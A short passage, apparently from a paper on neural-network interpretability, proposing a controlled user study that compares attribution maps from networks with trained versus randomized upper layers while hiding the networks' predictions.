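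A controlled study could separate these possibilities by giving some participants an interface to a network with trained upper layers and others the same interface with those layers randomized. The study would have to hide the network's predictions, since wrong labels would reveal which networks had random layers, and ask only whether the attributions made sense.
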